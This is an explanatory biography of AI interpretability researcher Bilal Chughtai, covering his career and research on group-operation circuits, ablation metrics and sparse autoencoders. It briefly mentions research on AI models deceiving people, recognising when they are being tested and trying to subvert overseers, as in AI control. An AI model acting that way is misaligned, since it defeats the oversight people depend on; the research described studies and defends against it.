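# Bilal Chughtai: career and research in AI interpretability

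## From Cambridge mathematics to Google DeepMind

Bilal Chughtai is an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, where he studies how neural networks work internally. He studied mathematics at Cambridge and entered the field through MATS, a mentoring programme, where he led a paper on how small networks learn to combine the elements of mathematical groups. At Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour, he helped write a long survey of the field's unsolved problems and worked on detecting deception in language models. He joined DeepMind in 2025 and now works mostly on Gemini, Google's family of language models.

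### What interpretability researchers study

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Training sets its constants, called weights, so nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that procedure by studying the weights and the network's internal activity. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who mentored Chughtai and later became the head of his team, described the field roughly as a bet that a trained network has learned some algorithm, and that the algorithms that fit most naturally into a stack of linear algebra are ones people can understand. He also warned that researchers in the field can very easily fool themselves.

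Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with each input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as being written in French.

Researchers disagree about the exact definition of a feature and about where to look for one. Single neurons are an obvious place to look, but early work on image models found some that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with too few neurons represents unrelated features with the same ones. Researchers then have to separate the features before they can study them. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread this evidence. On his account,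 the neurons of the old image model looked incoherent because of faults in its architecture and weak tools for inspecting it. With ordinary architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, he finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He offers this as a working hypothesis, and it is recent enough that the older view still shapes most of the methods Chughtai has used or criticised.

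A circuit is a part of a neural network that carries out one identifiable computation. Nanda's example in the interview is the induction head. Suppose a text has mentioned "Neel Nanda" five times and has just reached "Neel" again. "Nanda" is a good guess for the next word, but to make it, a language model has to use what followed "Neel" earlier. Attention heads, the components that retrieve information from earlier words, don't by default have access to which words were next to each other. The circuit solves this in two steps. An early head copies onto each word a record of the word before it, so the position of "Nanda" also stores "preceded by Neel". A later head, at the current "Neel", finds the position with that record and predicts "Nanda". Nanda and his colleagues first found this circuit in a two-layer toy model, and he has since seen it in nearly every model he has checked, up to 70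 billion parameters.

Ablation is the most common way to test an explanation like that. The researcher removes or overwrites part of the network's computation and checks whether the behaviour changes. If overwriting the later head's output stops the model from predicting "Nanda", the head contributed to that prediction. The result can depend a good deal on how the researcher overwrites the output, a problem Chughtai worked on in 2024.

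Lindsey (2026), writing for the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it out in their reasoning. Reading a model's output therefore reveals less than it used to, which makes methods that inspect activations directly more important for safety.

### Cambridge, the Met Office and MATS

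Chughtai studied mathematics at Trinity Hall, Cambridge, from 2017 to 2021 and left with a BA and an MMath. He recounts on his old homepage, *About me*, that after a short spell of pure mathematics he spent his last two years almost entirely on theoretical physics. Blake Sherwin supervised his final essay, which was about the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and the search in it for a polarisation pattern that would carry the imprint of gravitational waves from the universe's first moments.

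One summer as a student, he worked in Cambridge's department of applied mathematics and theoretical physics on PyRoss, a Python library for modelling epidemics and the measures against them. He also interned as a software engineer at Metaswitch Networks. After Cambridge he became a Foundation Scientific Software Engineer at the Met Office, the British weather service.

None of this had to do with AI. But on the same homepage Chughtai called himself an effective altruist, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and wrote that he believed in choosing his career on that basis. Many effective altruists rank the risks from advanced AI among the most important problems to work on, and his commitment to effective altruism is the documented background to his move into AI safety. By his own account, he had done about a year of technical AI safety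 work when he applied for PhDs in 2023, so he started around late 2022.

Chughtai entered the field through SERI MATS, as the programme was then called (SERI was a Stanford group concerned with existential risk). Its founders had noticed that many talented people wanted to do alignment research, and that many researchers would mentor them if someone introduced them. Evan Hubinger, the first mentor, took on seven people and spent his Fridays with them. MATS lists Chughtai as a fellow for the group-theory paper he wrote with Chan and Nanda. The programme now runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley, and some scholars continue for another 6 to 12 months in London.

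Nanda, who also studied mathematics at Cambridge and graduated in about 2020, told The Inside View that MATS scholars do independent research with advice from a mentor, so "intern" was the wrong word for them. He described himself as a fairly hands-off mentor who met each scholar once a week, suggested experiments, and helped when someone got stuck. His interviewer had heard that one-hour calls with him tended to last two hours. Nanda estimated that about two hours of his time per project each week led to good research. By the summer of 2023 he was mentoring nine scholars at once in his spare time.

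Supervision this light can only work if the scholars do nearly everything themselves, as Nanda said they did. It also depends heavily on choosing the right scholars. Nanda's later call for applications, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open*, describes an online phase for about 32 candidates, roughly eight of whom go on to 12 weeks of research in person. Prior experience seems to matter less than one might expect, since five of his eight scholars in an earlier round had done hardly any interpretability before. He has now worked with about 60 scholars, according to *Neel Nanda*, the MATS page about his research stream. Chughtai was among the early ones, and his paper was one of the first from the programme to reach a major conference. The interviewer filmed him presenting it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Hawaii and remembered SERI MATS as the only logo on it, because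 Chughtai and Nanda were both independent at the time.

### Independent research and Apollo

Chughtai then worked independently. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists two papers from 2024, one with Alan Cooney and Nanda on how language models recall facts and one with Dane Sherburn and Owain Evans on whether models can explain their own classifications.

Commenting on LessWrong as bilalchughtai around the turn of 2025, he wrote that nearly all junior researchers have an incentive to "paper grind" for longer than they should. He thought one good paper was worth having because it shows that a person can do the research. After that, he thought people with stable funding should put learning first, because hard problems require a deeper understanding than problems small enough to finish during MATS. He had stopped paper grinding about six months earlier, and would have stopped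 sooner if not for short-term grants, which reward visible progress.

By November 2024 he was at Apollo Research. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) lists him with that affiliation among its 16 authors. It also lists Lucius Bushnaq at Apollo, where the two wrote together again. He was still there in January 2025, when the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed him as second author.

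At the end of that November he more or less expected to leave for a PhD. In Chughtai (2024), *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, he advised junior safety researchers without firm plans to apply, arguing that applying takes little effort, a PhD offers more stability than short grants with about as much freedom, and a student can leave if something better turns up. He had several good offers himself by then and was "quite excited about the prospect", though he said he might not go. Five weeks later he announced that he was about to join the safety team of a frontier lab, one of the few companies that build the most capable models.

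### The case for and against joining a lab

Chughtai made the announcement at the start of an essay, *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* (Chughtai, 2025), which set out the considerations he had collected before accepting. He did not name the lab.

Much of the case for joining is access to a lab's own models and computing power. Some safety research makes little sense without them, such as testing an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities or deliberately building a misbehaving model to try out safety techniques on it. He thought interpretability research was coming to depend on them too, as its experiments grew more expensive.

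He also argued that research can affect AI systems more directly when it is done inside a lab. In his view, safety work matters only if it changes an important system that people go on to use. An outsider needs someone who works on that system to read the research, find it convincing and act on it. At a lab, persuading those people is part of a manager's job, although Chughtai warned that this does not always work. The argument is stronger for people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across the board) sooner, because outside ideas would have less time to reach the labs. The third large attraction was working with able and experienced colleagues, who help a researcher work faster.

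He weighed this against low neglectedness, a term from effective altruism for a problem that already has plenty of people working on it. Far more people want these jobs than the labs can hire, and the runner-up may be nearly as good. One commenter replied that the runner-up probably cares less about safety, and that the person who declines may then find no funding to do safety work anywhere else. That reply depends on funding being scarce outside the labs, but another commenter wrote of a "current abundance of funding". Chughtai's remark in the PhD post that grants for independent researchers had become much harder to get supports the first commenter, at least for people in the position he had been in.

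He expected little intellectual freedom because, in his view, most people who join a lab speed up an existing agenda. He thought most of the promising agendas in AI safety had started elsewhere and moved into the labs later. His example was AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers, which the non-profit Redwood Research pioneered. A commenter who had worked at a lab reported "a shocking amount of research freedom" and said it had led to a well-known paper on sparse autoencoders, but called the experience unrepresentative.

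He wrote most about the worry that the job would change his views in ways he would not now endorse. People drift towards the views of those around them, he wrote, and the typical lab employee is less frightened of future systems than the typical safety researcher. Owning company shares adds to this pressure. He thought the effect was weaker at Google DeepMind and Meta, where employees can sell their shares on the open market, than at OpenAI and Anthropic, where they rarely could. One commenter agreed that anyone who joins "will definitely" lose some focus on safety, but still favoured joining because a worried employee also influences the company a little. The essay includes evidence against that hope. In spring 2024 many of OpenAI's safety staff, some very senior, left after losing confidence that its leadership would give safety enough weight.

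Another concern was safetywashing, in which a company gains publicity from safety research that does nothing for safety or even makes models more capable. Chughtai thought this was hard to notice from the inside and impossible to predict, and suggested that researchers keep asking themselves whether their work is still good for the world. The commenter from the lab was less worried, arguing that companies have cheaper ways to win goodwill than research on existential risk, which most of the public finds strange. Someone else replied that influential figures and potential recruits do take such risks seriously, so appearing concerned has some value to a lab.

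The sharpest criticism came from a reader who thought safetywashing and the inherent danger of AGI were the two most important reasons against joining, and that Chughtai had put them near the end and treated them too briefly. The same reader objected that he never mentioned race dynamics, in which each lab's progress pushes its rivals to hurry. This criticism is mostly fair. Chughtai did write that every lab building AGI may be bringing a catastrophe closer, but he gave the point only one short paragraph and didn't discuss race dynamics.

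Another commenter thought people join labs mainly because the jobs bring more money and status, not for altruistic reasons. Chughtai replied that the post did present the altruistic case, and that he had covered both points under career capital, "though perhaps should have factored them out". Under that heading, the post presents high pay as a way to fund riskier work later or to give money away, which makes it another altruistic reason to join. Treated instead as a personal temptation, high pay would be a reason to distrust the rest of the list.

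One objection was specific to interpretability. If AGI still needs a fundamentally new idea, the people trying to understand how networks work may be the most likely to stumble on it, so their safety research could speed up the development of AGI, whose risks it is meant to reduce. The commenter who relayed this objection found it the most convincing argument against the field, but it did not change their mind.

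### At Google DeepMind

Chughtai joined Google DeepMind. He and seven others wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which its mechanistic interpretability team published on 1 December 2025, so he joined within eleven months of the essay. The choice fits two passing remarks in the essay, the one about shares and another that DeepMind's interpretability team, unlike Anthropic's, collaborates widely with outsiders.

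The latest record of his job title, from July 2026, is "Research Engineer, Safety, Google", on a copy of a list of signatories saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. His most recent posts as bilalchughtai, from June 2026, include one on Gemini's safety training and one on methods for comparing models. The interpretability team works on both subjects, so nothing suggests that he has changed roles.

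The list belongs to an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Chughtai had warned in his essay that lab employees may find it hard to speak publicly about AI safety because of explicit rules or fear of what their seniors would think. His signature is only weak evidence against this concern, because Nanda and Anca Dragan, Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment, also signed. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous.

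## How small networks learn group operations

At MATS, Chughtai led a paper on a puzzle left over from Nanda's research. Nanda had worked out how a small network learns modular addition, which works like arithmetic on a clock face, so that 5 + 4 makes 2 on a clock with seven hours. The task interested him because of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples but fails on new ones, then abruptly starts getting the new ones right after much more training on the same examples. Nanda told The Inside View a story that the discoverers of grokking had left a failed model running over a weekend and found it had learned the task when they returned, though he didn't know whether the story was true.

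Nanda's network represented each number as a rotation of a circle. Adding two numbers then means doing one rotation after the other, and a full turn leads back to the start. The same explanation covered modular subtraction, multiplication and division. Networks also grok the task of combining permutations (reorderings) of five objects, but the explanation did not cover this task, and Nanda had no idea how networks did it.

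He raised the puzzle at a party, where Sam Marks and Joe Benton suggested that the answer involved representation theory, a branch of mathematics that studies groups by turning their elements into matrices. Marks later sent Nanda a first draft of an algorithm, which contained the core idea. Nanda completed it and supervised the project that became *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023). Chughtai wrote the code, ran all the experiments and wrote the paper. Lawrence Chan, a former Berkeley PhD student who had also worked on the modular addition paper, helped clarify and frame the results and edited the manuscript. Later critics accepted that the algorithm would work but disputed Chughtai's evidence that networks use it.

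### Groups, matrices and the proposed algorithm

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The hours of a clock form a group under addition. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, called S5. The order of shuffles matters in S5. For example, swapping the first two cards of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but swapping the last two first gives CAB.

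A group representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On a seven-hour clock, ρ(a) can be the 2×2 matrix that rotates the plane by a sevenths of a turn. The standard representation of S5 comes from the four-dimensional version of a tetrahedron, which has five corners. Each permutation of the corners corresponds to exactly one rotation or reflection of the shape, and so to one 4×4 matrix. The sign representation assigns 1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. Both are irreducible, meaning that they don't split into smaller representations. S5 has six irreducible representations that a network could use, with dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6.

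The character of an element is the trace of its matrix, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. In a representation with d dimensions it never exceeds d, and it reaches d only for the identity matrix. The proposed algorithm relies on this fact. Given a and b, it has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score every possible answer c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

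If c is the right answer, then abc⁻¹ is the identity and the score is as high as it can be.

Take 5 + 4 on the seven-hour clock. The two rotations add up to nine sevenths of a turn, and the score of an answer c is 2cos(2π(9−c)/7). That is 2 at the right answer, c = 2, but the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 still get about 1.25. A second representation, which turns the circle twice as far for each hour, separates them better:

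| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One turn per seven hours | −0.45 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.25 | −0.45 | −1.80 | −1.80 |
| Two turns per seven hours | −1.80 | −0.45 | 2.00 | −0.45 | −1.80 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Sum | −2.25 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.80 | −2.25 | −0.55 | −0.55 |

The right answer scores highest in every representation, while the scores for wrong answers partly cancel, so the right answer's lead grows from 0.75 to 3.2. Nanda's rotations are a special case of this algorithm, and each frequency he found corresponds to one irreducible representation.

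Steps 1 and 3 are easy for a neural network because it can store the matrices in its weights. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two activations together, and the network can only do this using the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

### The evidence from S5

Chughtai and colleagues' most detailed evidence comes from a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of shuffles in S5. The network outputs 120 scores, one for each possible answer. The characters of two representations, sign and standard, explain 84.8% of the variance in those scores. When the researchers replaced the real scores with this approximation, the loss on new examples (a penalty for wrong or uncertain answers) fell by 70%, so the approximation had kept the information needed to answer correctly.

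The same two representations appeared inside the network. The lookup tables used only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, which matches the 16 entries of a 4×4 matrix plus the single entry of the sign. Of the 128 neurons, 119 encoded only the standard representation, seven encoded only the sign, and two never activated.

The product ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the standard representation's neurons, far less than the leftover traces of ρ(a) and ρ(b). But in ablation tests, removing those traces did not change the loss, while removing the standard representation's product term raised it from 2.38×10⁻⁶ to 7.55. That is worse than chance, since random guessing among 120 answers would give a loss of about 4.8. Removing the sign representation's product term raised the loss only to 0.0009.

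Chughtai and his co-authors could also follow the multiplication neuron by neuron for the sign representation. If s and t are each 1 or −1, then ReLU(s+t) + ReLU(−s−t) − ReLU(s−t) − ReLU(t−s) equals 2st, so four neurons are enough. They showed that the activations contained the product for the standard representation, but not how the neurons computed it.

The 84.8% figure is also somewhat favorable to the theory, because it comes from the main network. In three others with the same design, differing only in the random seed that sets the starting weights, the characters explained between 39% and 60% of the variance in the scores. The paper attributes this to ReLUs, which can only approximate matrix multiplication and leave other terms behind, and argues that it is not evidence against a complete understanding of the algorithms that matter. That explanation is plausible, but the leftover terms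 come from the step that the researchers had not taken apart.

The S5 network also grokked. The researchers tracked the process by measuring the loss using only the components that their algorithm predicts, and the loss on the training examples with those components removed. The network memorised its examples in the first 2,000 or so passes through the data. It then gradually built the general solution until about pass 87,000, with no visible improvement on new examples. After that, it shed the memorised solution, and its performance on new examples jumped. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, seems to drive the change, since the general solution does the same job with smaller weights. Nanda had earlier found the same pattern in modular addition, a quite different task. One run grokked twice, improving again after it learned a five-dimensional representation.

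### Weak and strong universality

Universality is the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Much interpretability research depends on some version of it, because researchers study small models in the hope of learning about larger ones. The paper distinguishes two versions. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in every network trained in a similar way. Under weak universality, networks share underlying principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily.

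Group operations make a good test because mathematicians have listed every irreducible representation of the groups involved, so a researcher can check which ones a network has learned. Chughtai trained networks on seven groups: two of clock arithmetic, two of the symmetries of polygons, and three of permutations. He trained two architectures on each group, the simple network above and a small transformer (the design behind language models), using four random seeds for each combination. In all 56 networks, a limited set of representations explained at least 90% of the variance in the lookup tables and output weights, which supports weak universality.

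The representations a network learned varied, even when only the random seed differed. All four transformers trained on S5 learned the sign representation. Two also learned the standard representation, and the other two learned "standard-sign", which multiplies each standard matrix by the shuffle's sign. Chughtai also trained 50 copies of the simple network on S5. Most learned two representations, usually sign and standard, but some learned more, and none learned the six-dimensional one.

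Chughtai had expected networks to prefer representations with fewer dimensions. They tended to, and the sign representation consistently came first, but they often learned five-dimensional representations too. They also favoured the standard representation over standard-sign, although both have four dimensions and standard-sign performs better for the same total size of weights. Someone who studied only the main S5 network would have seen just two of the six possible circuits.

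Changing the seed changes the circuits, which is good evidence against strong universality because that claim covers all similar networks. Nanda doubted that anyone had really believed it. The paper's more hopeful idea is a "periodic table" of features, which researchers could fill in by interpreting many copies of a model. Nanda admitted to The Inside View that a toy model was not much evidence for that. Another weakness in the case for weak universality is that it depends on having identified the shared algorithm correctly.

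### Cosets instead of matrix multiplication

In the same August 2023 interview, Nanda said newer research suggested the algorithm "might have just been completely wrong". He had not yet read the rebuttal and was leaving it to Chughtai to judge. He didn't name it, but it was very probably the work Stander, Yu and colleagues published as *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They thanked Chughtai for helpful discussions, and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

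They repeated the S5 experiment with the same design but reached a different conclusion. Suppose one shuffle follows another, and the question is whether the card that starts in place 5 ends up in place 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some place k. The second shuffle fills place 1 with the card from some place m. The card ends up in place 1 only if k = m. In the coset account, a neuron receives one number that depends on k (−4, −2, 0, 2 or 4) and another that depends on m (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4). The two cancel exactly when k = m, so a nonzero sum means the card has gone somewhere else. The ReLU outputs zero when the sum is negative, so another neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and final places, are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

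The name comes from group theory. The 24 shuffles that leave the card in place 5 where it is form a subgroup, a smaller group inside S5. The 24 that move it to place 2 form a coset of that subgroup, as do the 24 that move it to place 3, and so on. The neuron's input depends only on which coset each shuffle belongs to. Stander and colleagues found neurons that used other subgroups similarly. Over 99.2% of the neurons in their 228 networks varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall. When Stander and colleagues removed the remaining neurons from 128 networks trained on S5, accuracy stayed the same in 126.

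They then reviewed the original evidence and agreed that the weights concentrate on a few representations and that these weights are essential to performance. They also found the correlation between scores and characters. But they found no lookup table of matrices and no matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation.

Much of the evidence fits both accounts. The standard character of a shuffle is the number of cards it leaves in place, minus one. The trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) is therefore the number of cards that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts these agreements would produce the same scores as one that multiplies matrices and takes a trace. Recovering ρ(ab) from the activations doesn't distinguish them either, because a table of which card goes where is already a matrix for the shuffle.

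One experiment did seem to favour the coset account. When Stander and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which turns negative numbers positive, the average loss fell from about 2×10⁻⁶ to 4×10⁻¹³. This makes sense if the neurons detect whether two numbers cancel, but there is no reason to expect it under the matrix account.

Stander and colleagues' findings also complicate the universality result. Some of their circuits used the same subgroup in different runs but concentrated on different representations. Chughtai's method would count these as different circuits, although Stander and colleagues say they behave identically. How much networks vary therefore depends partly on what counts as a circuit.

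### A partial reconciliation

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both sides had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Their explanation uses a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. For the standard representation, these vectors are the five corners of the four-dimensional tetrahedron.

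Each neuron in a circuit belongs to a pair of corners, so a complete standard circuit needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. The neuron measures where its two shuffled corners fall along a fixed direction, shared by the whole circuit, and takes the difference. This explains why the measurements are combinations of entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b), as Chughtai had found, and why each input takes only a few values, one for each corner, as Stander had found. The sum over all the pairs depends only on how a candidate answer differs from the right one, and it penalizes only wrong answers, because they send corners to the wrong places.

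This account also solves a puzzle from the 2023 paper about how often networks learn each representation. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the standard representation and ten for standard-sign, so their circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively. The size of this set correctly predicts how the representations of S5 rank by how often networks learn them, while the number of dimensions does not. Chughtai had suspected that a better measure of complexity existed, and the size of the set appears to be that measure for S5.

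Wu and colleagues tested explanations more strictly than either earlier group. They turned each one into a program that must guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. A wrong or incomplete explanation should lead to a poor guarantee or a slow program. Of 100 networks they trained on S5, the program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. It gave no guarantee for roughly half, many of which had incomplete circuits or neurons that did not share a direction. The program based on the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network, although Wu and colleagues caution that the way they wrote it may have been too pessimistic. They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method and got results in the same direction, which weakens the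 evidence from the absolute-value test.

The neurons therefore do not multiply representation matrices as originally claimed, except for the sign representation. They do still use representations. In all of Wu's networks, each neuron used a single one, and the finding that networks differ between seeds also still holds. But the 2023 paper's claim to "completely characterize" the circuits was too strong, since even a more detailed theory accounts for only about half of the networks trained on one group. Chughtai turned to the reliability of such explanations the following year.

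### Why training finds representations

Newer work tries to derive these patterns from the mathematics of training instead of finding them in trained networks. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation, together with its mirror image where it has one. The proof covers an idealised network that squares its inputs instead of using a ReLU and is trained on the whole multiplication table. It therefore explains why representations appear, but not grokking, which requires examples left out of training.

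For groups in which order doesn't matter, the proof also gives the final scores. The right answer scores highest, and there are smaller false peaks where the network combines an input with itself. For 5 + 4 on the seven-hour clock, those peaks are at 5 + 5 = 3 and 4 + 4 = 1.

Chughtai had speculated that a network's random starting weights might reveal which representations it would learn. A proof by He and colleagues established a version of this for the same groups, showing that the representation that starts out strongest within a neuron almost always comes to dominate it. In their experiments on the 24 permutations of four objects, more neurons learned higher-dimensional representations, which begin with a larger share of the random weights. Chughtai's S5 networks tended towards lower-dimensional ones. The two results don't strictly conflict, because his networks had far fewer neurons,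 used ReLUs and trained with weight decay, all of which could favour circuits that need fewer resources.

The order of learning may be less arbitrary than it seemed in 2023. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), which extends the task from pairs to longer sequences, finds that networks learn a group's features greedily, in order of importance. But no general rule yet predicts which representations a given network will learn, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, poses this as an open problem for mathematicians.

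## Testing interpretability methods and detecting deception

The dispute over S5 was partly about what an ablation can prove. As an independent researcher in 2024, Chughtai examined ablation tests in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024).

### Scoring a circuit

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablating the rest of the model. If the model can still do the task, they call the circuit faithful. The most studied example is in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 should predict "Mary". It gives every possible next word a score, so researchers can measure how much higher "Mary" scores than "John". The circuit's faithfulness is this difference with everything else ablated, as a percentage of the difference in the full model. Kevin Wang and colleagues,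 who found the circuit, measured 87%.

That figure depends heavily on how Wang's team did the ablation. They described the circuit as a set of connections between components but tested it by ablating whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, which matches the description better, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured "Mary" more strongly than the whole of GPT-2 did. The score also depends on the replacement values. Wang's team replaced activations with their average over similar sentences about other people, and scores fell when Miller and colleagues took the values from one such sentence instead. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

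The score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after dividing. If the full model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's leads are 3 and 2, the average leads are equal and the score is 100%. Scoring each sentence separately gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real data, a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average could hide many sentences on which the circuit behaved quite unlike GPT-2.

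An ablation can also add misleading information. One of the other circuits they tested helps a model recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all the model's activations with averages, it got about a third of the answers right, as it would by guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it got none right, because those activations pointed to the other sport.

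Choosing one standard procedure would not settle which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. At each position in a string of letters, the model outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each letter. If a researcher sets that connection to zero, the model loses the position and fails, so the connection belongs to the circuit. If the researcher instead copies in the connection's value from another string, nothing changes because the position is the same, so the connection doesn't belong. Both answers are correct because the two kinds of ablation test different things. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers judged them against the answer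 for the kind of ablation the methods used.

These findings show that the 87% figure means little without the procedure used to measure it, and that Wang's team might have included different connections in the GPT-2 circuit if they had used another procedure. They don't show that the circuit is wrong. Miller and colleagues advised researchers to report exactly what they ablate, to test connections if they make claims about connections, and to check the worst cases as well as the average. The models were small even for 2024, but the argument about what an ablation measures doesn't depend on their size.

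Chughtai also studied factual recall and situational awareness in language models. *Summing Up the Facts*, his 2024 paper with Cooney and Nanda, found that models recall a fact by adding up several independent contributions, none of which has to be enough on its own. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of", some components promote words connected with the Colosseum, others promote countries, and both groups promote "Italy". The Situational Awareness Dataset, which he built with Rudolf Laine and others that year, tests whether a model knows that it is a language model and can act on that knowledge, for example by recognising whether it is being tested. The best model at the time, Claude 3 Opus, scored well below the human baseline. He also contributed to studies of unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model) and model tampering (modifying a model to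 evaluate what it can do).

### A survey of what was missing

At Apollo, Chughtai helped write a January 2025 survey of weaknesses across the field of interpretability. The survey was prepared for Schmidt Sciences, which funded it. Lee Sharkey managed the project and combined the views of 29 authors. Chughtai contributed substantially to the framing, writing and editing, and made all the figures.

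The survey divides the open problems into those concerning methods, applications, and the field's relations with society and government. It describes two approaches to methods. In reverse engineering, researchers split a network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Researchers doing concept-based work instead start with something people already care about, such as deception, and look for where the network represents it.

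Sharkey and colleagues found serious problems at every step of reverse engineering. On testing, they wrote that researchers had too often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and one of their examples was the series of conflicting explanations that began with Chughtai's 2023 paper. Their discussion of splitting networks into parts concentrated on sparse autoencoders, then the most popular tool for doing so.

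A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. Its first half converts one layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, and training pushes nearly all of those numbers to zero. Its second half has a dictionary of directions, one for each number. It multiplies each direction by its number and adds the results to rebuild the original activations. Because the dictionary can have far more entries than the layer has neurons, researchers hoped each entry would match one feature, even where superposition had mixed features together.

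The results were disappointing in several ways. When OpenAI researchers replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power. Larger dictionaries reduce such errors, but they tend to split a broad entry such as "cats" into separate entries for breeds. Sometimes an entry leaves out a case it should cover, as in "begins with e, except elephant". The entries also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally had no good entry for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on chats did.

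In the survey, Sharkey and colleagues called for a better theory of what the parts of a network are, methods that follow how those parts develop during training, and much stricter tests. They wanted researchers to predict the effects of changing a component, try their methods on networks whose workings they already know, and compare those methods on realistic tasks with ones that ignore a model's internals. This comparison matters most for safety, since they conceded that interpretability had so far produced few tools that anyone used to make leading systems safer. They also warned against exaggeration, and rejected as false the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's statement to a House of Lords committee that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem.

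### Features of the activations and features of the model

That January, Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, another Apollo researcher, made a more basic criticism in a LessWrong post. They argued that activation space interpretability, which tries to explain a layer's activations without looking at how the rest of the model uses them, may be doomed. Standard sparse autoencoders are one such method.

Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument depends on distinguishing features of the activations, which explain the statistical patterns in the numbers at one layer, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. The two can differ, and researchers cannot tell them apart from the activations alone. They gave four kinds of example.

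Some patterns in a model's activations come from the data. For example, a model might receive two numbers, x and y, and treat them as unrelated. If every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve, the activations will contain that curve. A researcher may find the curve and think it important, although the model doesn't use it.

A dictionary can also divide activations in the wrong places. Suppose the activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. A sparse autoencoder with 500 entries might cut the curve into 500 short segments, while the model uses 100 directions, with fine distinctions on the parts that matter for its computation and coarse ones elsewhere. Identifying the parts that matter requires examining the later layers.

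Sparsity can hide how features combine. For example, a model might process blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers might use colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four entries will learn one for each combination, because then only one is active for each object. Separate entries for colour and shape would describe the model better, but two would be active for each object, which the training penalises.

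The last problem is that calculations leave extra structure in the activations. For example, ten neurons can together approximate x², while the next layer uses only the one combination of them that gives the answer. The other nine independent directions are by-products, but the activations alone don't show this. In a large model, thousands of these calculations may overlap in the same layer. Their by-products could look meaningful, because each would respond to inputs related to its own calculation.

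Commenters mostly accepted the examples but thought the title too strong. One argued that a layer's activations contain everything the model needs for its prediction, so they are still a very good place to start. Another suggested testing whether a feature belongs to the model by changing it and watching the output. The reply was that this gives some evidence, but it would be hard to distinguish a true feature from one that points in nearly the same direction.

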